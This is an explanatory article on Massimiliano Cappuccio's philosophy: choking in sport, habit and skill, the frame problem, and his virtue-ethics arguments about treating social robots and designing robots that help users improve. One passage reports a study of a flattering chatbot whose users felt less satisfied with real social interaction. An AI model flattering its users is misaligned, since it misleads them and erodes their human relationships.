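# Massimiliano Cappuccio on virtue ethics, social robots and military autonomy

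## Who is Massimiliano Cappuccio, and what does his work on skill have to do with robots?

Massimiliano (Max) Cappuccio is a philosopher of cognition and technology ethicist at UNSW Canberra, the University of New South Wales campus at the Australian Defence Force Academy. He argues that how people treat robots matters morally, even if the robots feel nothing, because it shapes people's own habits and character. The argument belongs to virtue ethics, the family of moral theories that judges conduct by the character it expresses and cultivates. Cappuccio came to it largely by studying skill in sport, and he has since extended it from companion robots to soldiers and autonomous weapons.

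After undergraduate studies in Milan, Cappuccio wrote a master's thesis on Alan Turing and the origins of computationalism, the view that thinking is a form of computation. According to his UNSW Canberra staff profile, *Dr Max Cappuccio*, the thesis won a national prize and became a book. He defended his doctorate at Pavia in 2008, on mirror neurons and what philosophers of lived experience had written about empathy. Mirror neurons are brain cells that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it.

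Cappuccio worked at United Arab Emirates University from August 2011 to December 2018, where he was associate professor of cognitive science and directed the Cog Sci Lab, according to his author note in *Robotics Aids for Character Building* (Cappuccio, Sandoval and colleagues, 2021). While there, he began organising meetings on social robots, which are built to interact with people as a companion, assistant or teammate would. He then moved to UNSW Canberra and became deputy director of its Values in Defence and Security Technology group. In 2019 MIT Press published his edited handbook on embodied cognition and sport psychology.

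### Why skilled people choke

Embodied cognition is the view that thinking depends on the body and its skilled interaction with the world, not only on internal symbols or rules. Sport is a good subject for studying it. A tennis player returning a fast serve has no time to reason about the ball, but her return is not a reflex, because she adjusts it to the spin, the wind and her opponent's position. Her return is intelligent, even though she could not easily put into words how she does it.

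Cappuccio approached this kind of intelligence by studying choking, a marked drop in a skilled person's performance under pressure. It can happen to an athlete who has practised a movement for years and badly wants to succeed. Psychologists have two standard explanations. According to distraction theories, pressure fills the athlete's mind with worries, or draws her eyes to the opponent, and leaves too little attention for the task. According to self-monitoring theories, pressure makes her supervise movements that practice had made automatic, which disrupts them. The two explanations imply opposite remedies, since concentrating harder on the movement should help if the problem is distraction but make things worse if it is self-monitoring.

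In *Unfulfilled prophecies in sport performance* (2020), Cappuccio, the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff and the robotics researchers Fady Alnajjar and Jun Tani proposed a single mechanism behind both. They drew on active inference, a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts its own sensations and works to keep its prediction errors small. Harris, Wilkinson and Ellmers (2023) explain the process step by step in *From fear of falling to choking under pressure*. A penalty kick, one of the tasks on which they say athletes often choke, illustrates it.

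On this theory, the player's brain predicts before the kick how his leg will feel as it swings. The leg is still at rest, so the signals from his muscles and joints don't match the prediction. The brain can remove the mismatch by dropping the prediction, in which case the leg stays still, or by turning down the signals from the resting leg, which lets the body move until the prediction comes true.

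The brain turns a signal up or down depending on its precision, an estimate of how reliable the signal is (formally, the inverse of its variance). The player perceives a compromise between prediction and sensation, each weighted by its precision. Suppose sensation puts his foot two centimetres off its expected path. If the prediction is nine times as precise as the sensation, the sensation gets a tenth of the weight, so he perceives a deviation of 0.2 centimetres and the kick continues undisturbed. If the two are equally precise, he perceives a deviation of one centimetre and tries to correct it.

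Pressure shifts the weights in this way. An anxious player trusts his predictions less, so the signals from his body count for more. He corrects small deviations that he would normally ignore, which makes the kick more erratic. This produces further errors, which seem to confirm that his predictions are poor, and he trusts his own skill even less. Harris and colleagues credit the 2020 paper with the idea of this loop. At the extreme he may freeze, because signals that he is not moving outweigh the prediction that he will.

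In this model, self-monitoring creates the imbalance directly, because watching one's own leg amplifies the signals from it. Distraction leads to the same imbalance because worry takes away attention that would have supported the prediction. Cappuccio and colleagues still held that self-monitoring best explains the typical choke in competition. Their model also accounts for things coaches know well, such as why a fixed routine before the kick helps and why a loss of confidence makes matters worse.

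Harris and colleagues, who favour this model, wrote in 2023 that it still needed direct testing, and they note that studies of athletes' eye movements under anxiety have had mixed results. *Putting Pressure on Theories of Choking* also raises the possibility that some chokes involve neither distraction nor self-focus.

### Does knowledge help or hurt?

If attention to one's own movements can ruin them, perhaps skill doesn't consist in knowing facts about them. In *Wax On, Wax Off!*, Cappuccio, Miyahara and Ilundáin-Agurruza (2020) explored this idea through the film *The Karate Kid*. A karate master has his pupil wax and polish with repeated circular motions and doesn't tell him that these are the movements of karate blocks. Can anyone acquire a real skill without knowing what the exercise is for?

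They answer that a habit formed like this can contribute to a new skill, because habits have a purpose of their own. The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty called this motor intentionality, in which the body is directed at a result without explicitly representing the goal. His main case was Schneider, a neurological patient who could no longer make abstract movements on request, although he understood the words. In his workshop, he reportedly still made wallets. The leather and his posture must have differed from day to day, so the habit can't have been a fixed sequence of motions. The kind of situation and the kind of response stayed the same. Such habits are pre-reflective, meaning they operate in perception, feeling or movement before any deliberate judgement.

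At this stage Cappuccio and his co-authors held a moderate position, which they called Revised Habitualism, that left room for deliberate thought in planning and strategy. They rejected the "extreme" habitualism they found in the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017), for whom expert action excludes reflection. Writing alone three years later, Cappuccio took Dreyfus's side in *Dreyfus is right* (2023). His new thesis, Radical Habitualism, is that skill consists of know-how carried in habits, and that the more knowledge of facts and rules ("know-that") controls a performance, the less skilful the performance is.

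One of his three arguments starts from how people learn. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart had described a path from the novice, who applies fixed rules, to the expert, who sees at once what the situation calls for. On this view, rules are like training wheels on a bicycle. They help a beginner learn, but an expert no longer uses them, even unconsciously.

Another argument is that an instruction can guide only someone who already has a practical feel for the situations it covers. Rules and habits also succeed in different ways, since a description succeeds by being true and a habit succeeds by bringing the agent into better balance with her surroundings. The last argument is that experts' know-how is their own. They developed it through their own history of practice, it is fitted to particular circumstances, and they can rely on it without checking. Cappuccio contrasts this with a boxer who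 gets his instructions through a hidden earpiece, who may land the punch but relies on someone else's knowledge to do it.

Intellectualists take the opposing view. Robertson and Hutto (2023), who reject intellectualism in *Against intellectualism about skill*, define it as the claim that propositional knowledge always guides skilled performance. Intellectualists can appeal to everyday experience. Ski racers study the snow, adjust their posture and change tactics on the way down, and coaches' instructions often improve results. The philosopher Barbara Montero holds that experts in many fields deliberately try to improve even while they perform. Presented with the skiing example at a conference, Dreyfus answered that a skier stops performing as an expert the moment she starts monitoring herself.

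Most of the philosophers who discuss this answer find it hard to accept, but Cappuccio defends it. He first disputes the benefits. Experiments by the psychologist Rob Gray suggest that under pressure experts judge their own movements more accurately but perform them worse, and other studies find that explicit instructions about technique help novices but not experts. Next he argues that even when good results accompany instructions, the instructions need not be the cause. A person can apply a rule skilfully or clumsily. If applying it skilfully required a second rule, the second would require a third, and so on without end, so at some point the person must rely on know-how alone. Cappuccio takes this argument from the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Finally, he separates skill from success. A golfer who takes up meditation may putt better, but the skill he has acquired is in meditation.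 On this view, many fine performances are skilled in some moments and merely successful in others.

The last move is the weakest, because if "skilful" means "controlled by habit", a champion who thinks while performing could never count against the theory. Cappuccio concedes that his thesis is partly normative, a proposal about which performances should be called skilful. Fridland (2014) raises a different objection in *They've lost control*. She argues that Dreyfus and his intellectualist opponent Jason Stanley both reduce control to something passive and automatic, and so cannot explain how a performer adjusts and guides her actions. Cappuccio has a better answer to this objection. Psychologists who call an action automatic do not mean that it is rigid, and a trained habit can be what lets a performer make such fine adjustments.

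He has continued to work on the topic, and UNSW Canberra lists his 2025 article *Cybernetics and the skilled mind: Pre-reflective action control in high performance*. The moderate position of 2020 would be enough for his ethics, however. A moral argument about habits can accept that deliberation is useful, as long as habits are intelligent and shape what people notice and do before they deliberate.

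### Why rules run out

Much of Dreyfus's case against rules came from his study of artificial intelligence, including the frame problem, which is the difficulty an artificial agent has in telling which facts are relevant in an open-ended situation. Cappuccio took up the same problem in work with the philosopher Michael Wheeler, including a 2012 chapter called "Ground-Level Intelligence".

Suppose a hospital robot has a rule against waking sleeping patients, and one night there is smoke in the corridor. The programmer can add an exception for fire, but then the robot must distinguish a fire from burnt toast and an emergency from a drill, and ignore irrelevant facts such as the colour of the curtains. A list of relevant facts isn't enough, because which facts are relevant changes with the situation. A further rule could specify which list to use, but that rule would also have to be applied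 in the right situations. Cappuccio sees this as the same regress that Ryle found in skill. People mostly escape it because practice has made them familiar with their surroundings, so the relevant things stand out. When something unexpected happens, Wheeler suggests, they form rough, short-lived representations on the spot, tied to what they are doing.

The frame problem counts against hand-written rules as a complete guide to action, but it now counts much less clearly against machines in general. In 2023 Cappuccio wrote that attempts to build general AI out of descriptions and stored rules of thumb had systematically failed. Language models learn from enormous numbers of examples rather than from a programmer's list of facts, and they now cope with many open-ended situations.

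Within that limit, it also applies to ethics. In Dreyfus's view, which Cappuccio reports with sympathy, practical wisdom (*phronesis* in Greek) is the moral counterpart of skilled action. It is the ability to see what virtue requires in a particular situation. A rule against lying does not settle whether keeping quiet at a deathbed would be a deception or a kindness. A machine with only moral rules would be in the hospital robot's position, but with more at stake. Cappuccio and colleagues still call the careful implementation of rule-based and outcome-based ethics indispensable in many cases, including self-driving cars, but they doubt whether that is all there is to the moral role of machines.

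### From skill to character

Virtue ethics focuses on the person, including what her conduct shows about her character and how it shapes that character. Outcome-based theories focus instead on which action brings the most benefit, and duty-based theories on which action respects people's rights and dignity. In both the Aristotelian and Confucian versions of virtue ethics, people become generous or patient largely through practice. They imitate good examples, correct their faults, and repeat the better response until it comes naturally. Noticing that someone needs help is part of being generous, and a generous person usually helps without having to reason her way to it.

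This is very close to what Cappuccio says about athletes, and it connects his work on skill to robots. People tend to anthropomorphise, perceiving human features such as goals and feelings in things that may lack them. Cappuccio and colleagues observe that people often feel inclined to see social robots as moral patients, entities towards which actions can be right or wrong, whether or not those entities can act morally themselves. A person may know that a robot feels nothing and still flinch when somebody hits it.

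If moral character resembles a trained skill, it is trained by repeated responses, and people's responses to lifelike robots are partly social. Someone who shouts at such a robot every evening is practising a social response, whatever he believes about the machine, much as the boy in the film was practising karate while he believed he was doing chores. Cappuccio's case for moral consideration towards robots builds on this idea, as does his proposal to design robots that help people improve.

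The claim that practice with robots carries over to how people treat each other needs the most support, and his own theory of skill makes it harder to defend. In 2023 he insisted that know-how is closely fitted to the circumstances in which a person acquired it. The waxing motion carries over to a karate block because the two movements are nearly the same. The analogy with skill cannot establish whether shouting at a robot is that close to shouting at a child, which is a question about human psychology.

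## Why would a robot that feels nothing deserve moral consideration?

Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019), in *Sympathy for Dolores*, argue that people ought to give social robots moral consideration, even though the robots feel nothing and have no rights. Dolores is a robot in the television series *Westworld*, in which people torture lifelike machines for entertainment. Many people feel that this would be wrong even if the machines could not suffer. Cappuccio and his colleagues try to justify that feeling without claiming that robots have an inner life.

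Cappuccio and colleagues first reject two arguments for robot rights. The first bases rights on a robot's properties, such as sentience or free will. They reply that there is no scientific reason to think even the most complex service robots are minimally sentient. The second treats rights as social conventions, which a society could extend to robots that take part in its life, much as it has given legal standing to companies. They accept that social relations can justify some consideration, but see no reason why this must take the form of rights. People can work and talk with a robot without granting it a status like their own. Borrowing a test from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, they ask whether anyone would put the preservation of a robot above the rights of a human being. They think people today would not, because people see robots as tools.

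That last point concerns current attitudes, which can change. If rights are conventions, a society that came to value some robots as highly as people could give them rights. The paper shows that people can have social relations with robots without owing them rights, which is enough for its purposes.

### The argument from character

The paper's own argument runs like this:

1. Conduct is good or bad partly because of the character that it expresses and cultivates.
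2. Character consists largely of habits of feeling and behaviour, which people form pre-reflectively, by repetition.
3. Social robots prompt many of the same feelings and behaviours as people and animals do, even in users who know that they are machines.
4. Repeating these responses strengthens the habits behind them, whatever the user believes about the robot.

Cappuccio concludes that cruelty to a social robot expresses and strengthens a cruel disposition, so how people treat social robots matters morally, even though robots have no feelings, dignity or rights.

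Cappuccio and colleagues object to cruelty towards robots mainly because it reveals a defect in the abuser, but also because it makes the defect worse and sets other people a bad example. Whether such cruelty makes anyone worse is an empirical question, but the charge that it reveals a defect doesn't depend on what the abuser does next. Sparrow, in *Virtue and Vice in our relationship with robots*, defends this charge even for people whose later behaviour stays the same, although he doubts that kindness to a robot reveals anything good. The charge does require that the abuser in some way perceives a victim, so someone who kicks a robot as he would kick a jammed door may have a bad temper but isn't being cruel.

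### Why robots and not cars?

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh had already raised three objections to arguments of this kind. The "application problem" is that virtue ethics has no clear criterion for which things deserve virtuous treatment. The "justification problem" is that virtue ethics doesn't explain why those things deserve such treatment and others don't. If a person can practise cruelty on a robot, why not on a car, a toy or a character in a computer game?

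Cappuccio and colleagues answer both with recognition theory, which studies how people acknowledge each other as persons and thereby acquire social roles. A car responds to its driver, but nothing in its behaviour looks like acknowledgement. A social robot reacts to its user's words and emotions in ways that she naturally reads as social. It seems to treat her as someone, so she treats it as someone in return. This is pseudo-recognition, because only the user really recognises the other, but Cappuccio and colleagues think it is enough to engage her social habits.

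Recent experiments support this answer only in part. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 201 people videos of someone mistreating a spider-like, a two-legged or a humanoid robot. Whether people extended moral consideration to the robot depended on how human it seemed. However, *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) compared aggression towards a robot, a smart speaker and a tablet, and found no significant difference in sympathy for the three. People sympathised more with the robot than with the tablet only when the treatment was neutral. Since Cappuccio's paper counts voice assistants among the devices that invite recognition, this result counts more against its emphasis on robots with bodies than against the idea of pseudo-recognition.

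Toys are a harder case, because a child can be tender or vicious to a teddy bear even though it never appears to acknowledge anyone. Apparent recognition may therefore strengthen social habits, but it can't be necessary for exercising them. The paper later suggests, more convincingly, that moral judgement should depend on how vivid the interaction is and how closely it resembles one between people. Robots usually rank above toys on this scale, with no sharp line between them.

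Coeckelbergh's remaining objection is that the argument is indirect, because it values robots only as reflections of human virtue and so keeps humans at the centre of morality. Cappuccio and colleagues reply that the moral significance arises in the relationship, and that virtue can mean living in balance with everything in one's environment, natural or artificial. This reply makes virtue ethics less focused on the self, but the argument remains indirect. On their own account, mistreating a robot harms the user, who fails to become a better person.

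### How obedience could breed entitlement

Much of the paper is about ordinary use rather than torture. People learn who they are partly from how others treat them, and someone treated as a parent or a manager tends to grow into the role and its responsibilities. A social robot typically treats its owner as a master, obeying every order, ignoring rudeness and never questioning him. Among people, authority usually comes with some expectation of wisdom, expertise or accountability, but a robot's owner gets it simply by being human. Cappuccio and colleagues fear that an owner treated this way every day will come to expect service without challenge and lose practice in considering others, a process that the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. In the worst case, he might go on to abuse living beings.

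They admit that there is little evidence for this process, which they derive from a description of how recognition normally works. They also speculate that robot servants could corrupt their owners more than human slaves would. A slave's presence at least indirectly calls the master's conduct into question, whereas an owner who knows that his robot feels nothing can enjoy his power without guilt. This doesn't fit well with their claim elsewhere that such knowledge makes no moral difference. If knowing that the robot is a machine removes the owner's sense of responsibility, then his beliefs do change how the relationship affects him.

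The worry about entitlement stems from what the paper calls the "anthropomorphizing while dehumanizing" paradox. Makers design social robots so that people will respond to them as if the robots had feelings and a will, but sell them as property that people can command and throw away. The more autonomous the robot seems, the more its position resembles that of a slave.

Designers could try to avoid the contradiction between treating a robot as a companion and owning it by making robots less human-like. But a robot may need to seem like a companion to win the trust of a child, an elderly person or a patient with disabilities. Designers could instead encourage owners to care about their robots, but an owner might then become too attached to dispose of a robot when he should. More affection could also worsen the contradiction, because he would still own the robot.

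The paper leaves the paradox unsolved, but Cappuccio looked for a solution in two talks. *Pinocchio Doctrine* rejects the choice between slave and companion. It compares social robots to Pinocchio, the wooden puppet who wants to become a person, and calls them "proto-creatures", made to recognise others and be recognised by them, even if they never fully manage it. A good creator welcomes their growing independence. *Virtuous social robots, value creation, and social recognition theory* turns this into advice for designers. Each robot should have needs of its own and a personality that grows out of its history with its owner, and it should be able to decline some requests. Cappuccio also calls for a new concept of ownership and suggests that people could value robots somewhat as they value works of art.

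A robot that sometimes refuses requests would at least interrupt its owner's sense of total command. But the company that sells it decides what it may refuse, and an owner who knows this may feel that a refusal is a product setting. An irreplaceable personality would also deepen the attachment that the 2019 paper warned about. Art is a more promising model, since people already own paintings and accept that they shouldn't slash them. However, they don't suppose that a painting has a will, and the paradox arises because the robot appears to have one.

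### Three test cases

The paper considers a worker who dismantles old social robots or kicks walking prototypes to test their balance. Over time he gets used to seeing them as machines. Cappuccio and colleagues don't blame him, because he never formed a social relationship with the robots and his job requires him not to.

This seems the right verdict, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument. If habits form whatever a person believes, a man who kicks lifelike robots all day should be forming one, even if he understands his job. One could answer that a surgeon cuts people open every day without becoming cruel because she is practising careful repair. On this view, the habit a person forms depends partly on what he thinks he is doing. But an owner who kicks his robot for fun can then reply that he is playing a game, and his critic has to show that he is practising cruelty rather than make-believe.

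In another case, parents can no longer afford to maintain their child's robot dog. The paper advises them to take her attachment seriously, perhaps by holding a funeral, so that she learns to cope with loss as she might when a pet dies. Nyholm (2023) recounts in *Social Robots and Society* that owners of Sony's AIBO robot dogs in Japan have held such funerals. The child's case is the paper's most convincing example, because her grief is real even if the dog feels nothing. But the same advice would apply to a lost teddy bear, so the example lends little support to the claim that robots are special.

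The last case compares a man who collects sex robots in order to rape and torture them with one who does the same things in a supervised programme to overcome violent tendencies. Cappuccio and colleagues condemn the collector and judge the patient differently. Even for the collector's behaviour, they prefer good examples, design guidelines and codes of etiquette to a ban, and they would leave adults largely free in private. If repetition strengthens habits, as their theory holds, there is some reason to fear that the programme would reinforce the patient's violent tendencies, though a therapist's supervision may well change what he learns. Only the results of such treatment could settle the question.

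### Can't people tell a robot from a person?

Recognition is normally mutual, but a robot only imitates its half. Cappuccio and colleagues reply that the human half is real, since the pleasure an owner takes in dominating a robot is genuine and can reinforce the habit. Two years earlier, in the seminar *Can robots be social companions?*, Cappuccio (2017) described making robots as a form of human self-stimulation, like art and literature, and held that the relationship is not comparable to ordinary social interaction. Self-stimulation can form habits, but if the relationship is unlike one between people, there is less reason to expect those habits to affect how the owner treats people.

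A related objection is that a person with practical wisdom can see that a robot is not a person, and can save her compassion for those who need it. The paper's reply is that people can't switch their moral habits on and off at will. Compassion is partly automatic, and someone who trains herself to feel nothing when a lifelike thing cries out may blunt the sensitivity she needs with people. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks of wisdom as a calculation that overrules feeling, but it is less effective if wisdom is itself a trained way of seeing, as Cappuccio believes. A person might then learn to see robots differently without suppressing anything, as the worker in the paper's example seems to do.

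The philosopher Gilbert Harman challenged virtue ethics as a whole, using psychological experiments to argue that situations determine much of what people do and that character traits may not exist. Cappuccio and colleagues answer with Aristotle's distinction between a virtuous person and a merely "continent" one, who does the right thing while wanting to do otherwise. Experiments that record only outward behaviour miss this inner struggle. Cappuccio and colleagues concede that character can be fragmented, and claim only that people develop fairly stable dispositions that are consistent within a limited range of situations. This defends the existence of character but somewhat weakens the argument about robots, because a person who can be patient at work and short-tempered at home can also be brutal to robots and gentle with people.

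### What kind of moral patient is this?

Cappuccio and colleagues say that social robots should count as moral patients, a term that usually implies that we owe duties to the thing itself. On their account, nobody can wrong a robot in this way. They accept that people may have obligations about how they treat robots, but these need not be obligations *to* the robots. Immanuel Kant took a similar view of dogs. He thought that a man who has his old dog shot because it can no longer work breaks no duty to the dog, but damages his own humanity. Kant's dog was not a moral patient in the usual sense, and neither is a robot like Dolores. It would be clearer to drop the label and say that how people treat robots matters morally.

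This places the paper between the views of the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the robot ethics researcher Kate Darling. According to Nyholm, Bryson thinks people should build robots only as tools and avoid making any to which they would have obligations. Cappuccio's view is compatible with hers about what robots are, but he thinks that treating a human-like thing as a mere tool can harm the person who does it. Darling has proposed legal protection for social robots. Her concern is close to Cappuccio's, since she thinks people's tendency to empathise is worth protecting even when it is misplaced.

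David Gunkel and Coeckelbergh base moral standing on how people relate to robots. In *Towards a social-relational approach*, Coeckelbergh (2010) argues that moral consideration should depend on how a robot appears to people within a particular relationship and society. This consideration would be weaker than rights but still include some obligations towards robots. Cappuccio also focuses on relationships, but he cares about them because of their effect on human character.

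Quick (2022), in *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots*, draws a stronger conclusion from empathy. Quick argues that people's feelings for robots are genuine, and that people can experience a robot as a being with experiences, whatever it really is. When a robot seems to act intentionally, they perceive its actions as coming from such a being. Quick's final premise is that people owe consideration to anything they perceive this way, and that ignoring the perception is a kind of brutality. The step from perception to obligation is doubtful. As Quick notes, someone can genuinely love a person who turns out not to be what he imagined, but his love gives the imagined person no claim on him.

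In *How could you even ask that?*, Elder (2020) draws on Confucian ethics to combine concern for appearances with concern for inner life. Mourners treat a corpse with respect although they know the person is gone, and funeral rites help shape their feelings well. Music also stirs emotions that people can cultivate, and nobody asks whether the music is conscious. Elder thinks robots could play a similar role, but insists that a real relationship requires the other party to have a point of view. This view keeps most of what is attractive in Cappuccio's position without calling the robot a moral patient.

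The 2019 paper claimed that robots are not moral patients in their own right, partly because robots were so simple at the time. Conversational AI is no longer that simple. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial in which people who used a flattering chatbot felt nearly as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. A chatbot's fluency is weak evidence that it feels anything, because language models learn from vast amounts of human writing. But Nyholm notes that the philosopher David Chalmers has taken seriously the idea that language models might at some point become conscious, and the 2019 paper conceded that nobody knew how to tell when a robot meets the requirements for being a moral patient. If a machine could suffer, the argument from character would still apply, but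 it would leave out the main reason not to hurt the machine, which is that it would suffer.

### Does cruelty to machines carry over to people?

In the most direct recent test, *How Human is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) asked American supervisors to work with ChatGPT in a particular emotional tone. The supervisors then answered an email from an imaginary employee who had forgotten a required product test. Those who had blamed ChatGPT wrote more hostile replies than those who had praised it, with average hostility ratings of 2.08 and 1.21. Because the reported difference is between blame and praise, praise may have made people less hostile rather than blame making them more so. An effect within a single session could also be a passing mood, whereas Cappuccio's argument is about lasting habits.

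Other studies suggest that people don't carry their behaviour toward machines over to humans. In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, Hiniker, Wang and colleagues had children use the word "bungo" with a conversational agent that spoke slowly. Many playfully tried it on their parents, but when a researcher spoke slowly to them, only 18% of 22 children used it, according to GeekWire. Hiniker told the University of Washington (2021) that subtler effects on children's tone or language remained possible. Two researchers at Brigham Young University surveyed and observed 274 adults and found no sign that digital assistants made them ruder to others, according to Neuroscience News' *Are Siri and Alexa making us ruder?*.

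People who abuse robots may already have been unpleasant. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (2018) reports the correlation in its title. This correlation fits the claim that abuse reveals character, but it can't show that abuse changes character. The claim about bad examples has mixed support. Rocking Robots reported on experiments by Taeshik Gong (2025) in which people watched videos of customers mistreating service robots. Some witnesses were drawn to imitate the rudeness, while others felt empathy and were kinder to the robot.

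Flattering chatbots provide a partial test of the claim about entitlement, since users receive approval without having to give anything in return. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used one for three weeks reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social interactions than people who used a neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not show the inflated self-importance that Cappuccio and his co-authors predicted, as they neither rated themselves more favourably compared with the average person nor became less intellectually humble. However, none of the participants was commanding a robot servant, and habits of command might take years to form.

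Human-like robots could worsen how people treat each other even when nobody abuses the robots. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* describes research led by Hye-young Kim, which found that people became more likely to mistreat real people when AI seemed more human-like. PsyPost reports that the work included five main experiments, with both humanoid robots and chatbots. Seeing human qualities in a machine apparently led participants to see people as more machine-like. This strengthens the case for escaping the paradox by making robots less human-like, though the 2019 paper judged the drawbacks of doing so too great. A designer who gives a robot a more convincing emotional life so that its owner will treat it kindly could also make the owner less considerate towards people.

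## Can robots help people become better?

If mistreating robots can train bad habits, well-designed robots might train good ones. Cappuccio, Eduardo Sandoval, Omar Mubin, Mohammad Obaid and Mari Velonaki developed this idea in a position paper, *Can Robots Make Us Better Humans?*, which appeared online in 2020 and in print in 2021. They call their approach "virtuous robotics", which means designing human-robot interaction to help users improve their own character. The paper opened a special issue of the *International Journal of Social Robotics* that the five edited. In the editorial, Cappuccio and colleagues hope people can use robots to cultivate compassion, honesty and generosity, and to manage anger and envy.

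### The user does the moral work

Most work on machine ethics tries to make the machine itself behave well, by giving it duties or having it calculate which action brings the most benefit. Suppose a man snaps at his wife in front of a household robot. A robot that applied duties would have to decide whether he had wronged her, and one that calculated outcomes would have to predict whether stepping in would help. A robot built on Cappuccio's approach could ask him later whether he had meant to sound so harsh. It would not need to be a moral agent to help him, because he would be the one who had to judge whether he had done wrong, apologise if necessary and try to do better.

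Cappuccio told UNSW that such a robot can remind, coach or encourage its user, and that it works like a mirror, making the user aware of what he is doing. He gave robots this modest role partly because they were not intelligent enough to understand people and social situations. That reason has weakened as conversational AI has improved. Virtue ethics offers a better reason, that a person doesn't become patient by having someone else be patient for him, and this holds however intelligent robots become.

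The robot still needs enough social understanding to tell a harsh remark from a private joke, so that it asks its question at a sensible moment. This is a small version of the frame problem, but the robot's mistakes matter less because the man can ignore a silly question.

Cappuccio and colleagues distinguish this role from that of a moral "enabler", a technology that creates the conditions for moral growth, for example by freeing people from urgent needs. A washing machine is an enabler because it gives its owner a free evening, which she may spend helping a neighbour or watching television. They also want robots to be "facilitators and enhancers", which contribute directly to the user's moral development in practical situations. A robot would do this if it helped the owner keep her promise to visit the neighbour.

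UNSW's example of a virtuous robot is Kaspar, a child-sized humanoid first built by the University of Hertfordshire in 2005. It now helps children with autism and learning difficulties. Kaspar says "that hurts" when a child hits it and "that feels good" when the child touches it gently. The robot only has to distinguish a blow from a stroke and play the matching sentence. The child can learn to connect rough handling with pain, and can experiment without hurting anyone. Velonaki told UNSW that Kaspar does not replace the therapist, the family or the school.

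Sandoval, who tried exercise and meditation apps on himself, thinks that human company cultivates virtue best and that social robots probably come second, ahead of phone apps. His experience with apps is weak evidence of how a robot would have compared. In the special issue, Chris Chesher and Fiona Andreallo suggest that robots have one advantage because a robot's face and gaze can make people feel that their conduct is under moral scrutiny.

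### What the experiments measured

Mubin, Cappuccio and three colleagues tested whether a robot's presence keeps people honest. They gave an exam to 56 students in 14 groups of four. Nao, a small humanoid robot, supervised some groups, a person supervised others, and the rest had no supervisor. Hardly anyone cheated openly in any condition, so the experiment could not show whether a robot prevents cheating. The students talked significantly more when Nao supervised them.

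In *Towards the applicability of the social robot*, Ahmad, Adeola and Mubin later compared an active robot invigilator with a passive one. Participants rated both highly, but the ratings measured their opinion of the robot, not their honesty. Even if the robot had stopped all cheating, that would have shown only that students behave while they are being watched. A student who keeps his eyes on his own paper for that reason is at best "continent" in Aristotle's sense.

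Fady Alnajjar, Cappuccio and colleagues worked with autistic children on attention, which people need to respond to each other. A Nao robot with an added display led each child through a 13-section scenario, presenting emotional cues and prompting responses. The system scored the child's attention from face attention, joint attention and responses to sounds, and used earlier scores to adapt the sessions. After a pilot with six children, the researchers ran a longer study and reported that the customised sessions increased engagement and attention. Their main figure, 82.4%, is the system's accuracy in measuring a child's attention, not the child's improvement. The results cover only attention during sessions with the robot, so they don't show whether the children became kinder.

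The recycling game in *PeppeRecycle* (Castellano, De Carolis and colleagues, 2021) came closer to teaching a good habit. Fifty-one Italian schoolchildren aged seven to nine competed against Pepper, a humanoid robot, to choose the right bin for real pieces of rubbish. Each player had three turns, and a human judge ruled on the answers. Pepper congratulated or encouraged the child and added facts, such as how long a plastic bottle takes to decompose.

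Afterwards, 84.3% of the children matched plastic and metal to the right bin, 84.3% matched paper and 90.2% matched glass. But the researchers did not give this test before the game, so the children may already have known the answers. The children felt more capable of recycling after playing, though without a comparison group it is unclear whether the robot made the difference or any recycling lesson would have done the same.

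Cappuccio and colleagues call this study "decisive empirical evidence" and write that the children acquired recycling habits. The study doesn't support that claim, because Castellano and colleagues collected answers on the day of the game. They call for longer studies to find out whether the good behaviour persists.

### Can kindness to a robot be a virtue?

Sparrow (2020), a sceptic who also contributed to the special issue, argues in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots* that cruelty to a robot can show real vice but kindness to it cannot show real virtue. He imagines someone who pats her robot dog every day, takes it for walks and gives it treats. He finds nothing admirable in this, although he would condemn a man who beat the same robot.

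Sparrow argues that a person who attempts murder by a hopeless method is still nearly as bad as a murderer. But a hopeless attempt to help somebody casts doubt on the helper's motives, because a person who really cared would have tried to find out what works. Neither cruelty nor kindness can affect how a robot feels, and on Sparrow's view this counts against kindness to robots but does little to excuse cruelty to them.

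His other argument rests on practical wisdom. Aristotle held that every virtue requires it, and it includes understanding how the world works. Kindness aims at the welfare of sentient creatures, and a wise person knows that a robot has no welfare. Vice doesn't require such wisdom, so a cruel person can be mistaken about his victim and still be cruel. Sparrow allows exceptions. Someone who winces when a robot dog gets kicked may be showing concern for real dogs, and someone who reasonably mistakes a robot for a living animal may be showing real kindness.

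Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, replies that vice requires knowledge too, since a person who sets out to do harm has to know how. He also asks how many false beliefs a person can hold before their behaviour stops being virtuous. If a man is kind to his dog but wrongly thinks that it understands every word he says, his kindness is surely still virtuous. Sparrow can accept this, because the dog benefits whatever its owner believes, whereas a robot cannot benefit.

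Coeckelbergh's better reply is that someone may act kindly towards a robot, knowing that it feels nothing, as practice for being kinder to people later. Pilots train in flight simulators in the same way. Someone who practises kindness this way has a sensible goal and no illusions about the robot, so it is hard to see what practical wisdom she lacks.

Sparrow largely concedes this. He allows that people could become kind by practising on a robot, but denies that the practice is itself kindness. He also accepts that if how people treat robots shapes how they treat each other, there may be a case for robots that encourage kindness, though cruelty to those robots would presumably carry over too.

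Sparrow's objection therefore hardly affects virtuous robotics. When a robot reminds a father to listen to his daughter, his patience is directed at her, and she can benefit from it. A child who strokes Kaspar is practising on a machine, but the lesson succeeds only if he becomes gentler with other children. Sparrow's argument does count against the more ambitious idea that treating a robot well is a moral achievement in itself.

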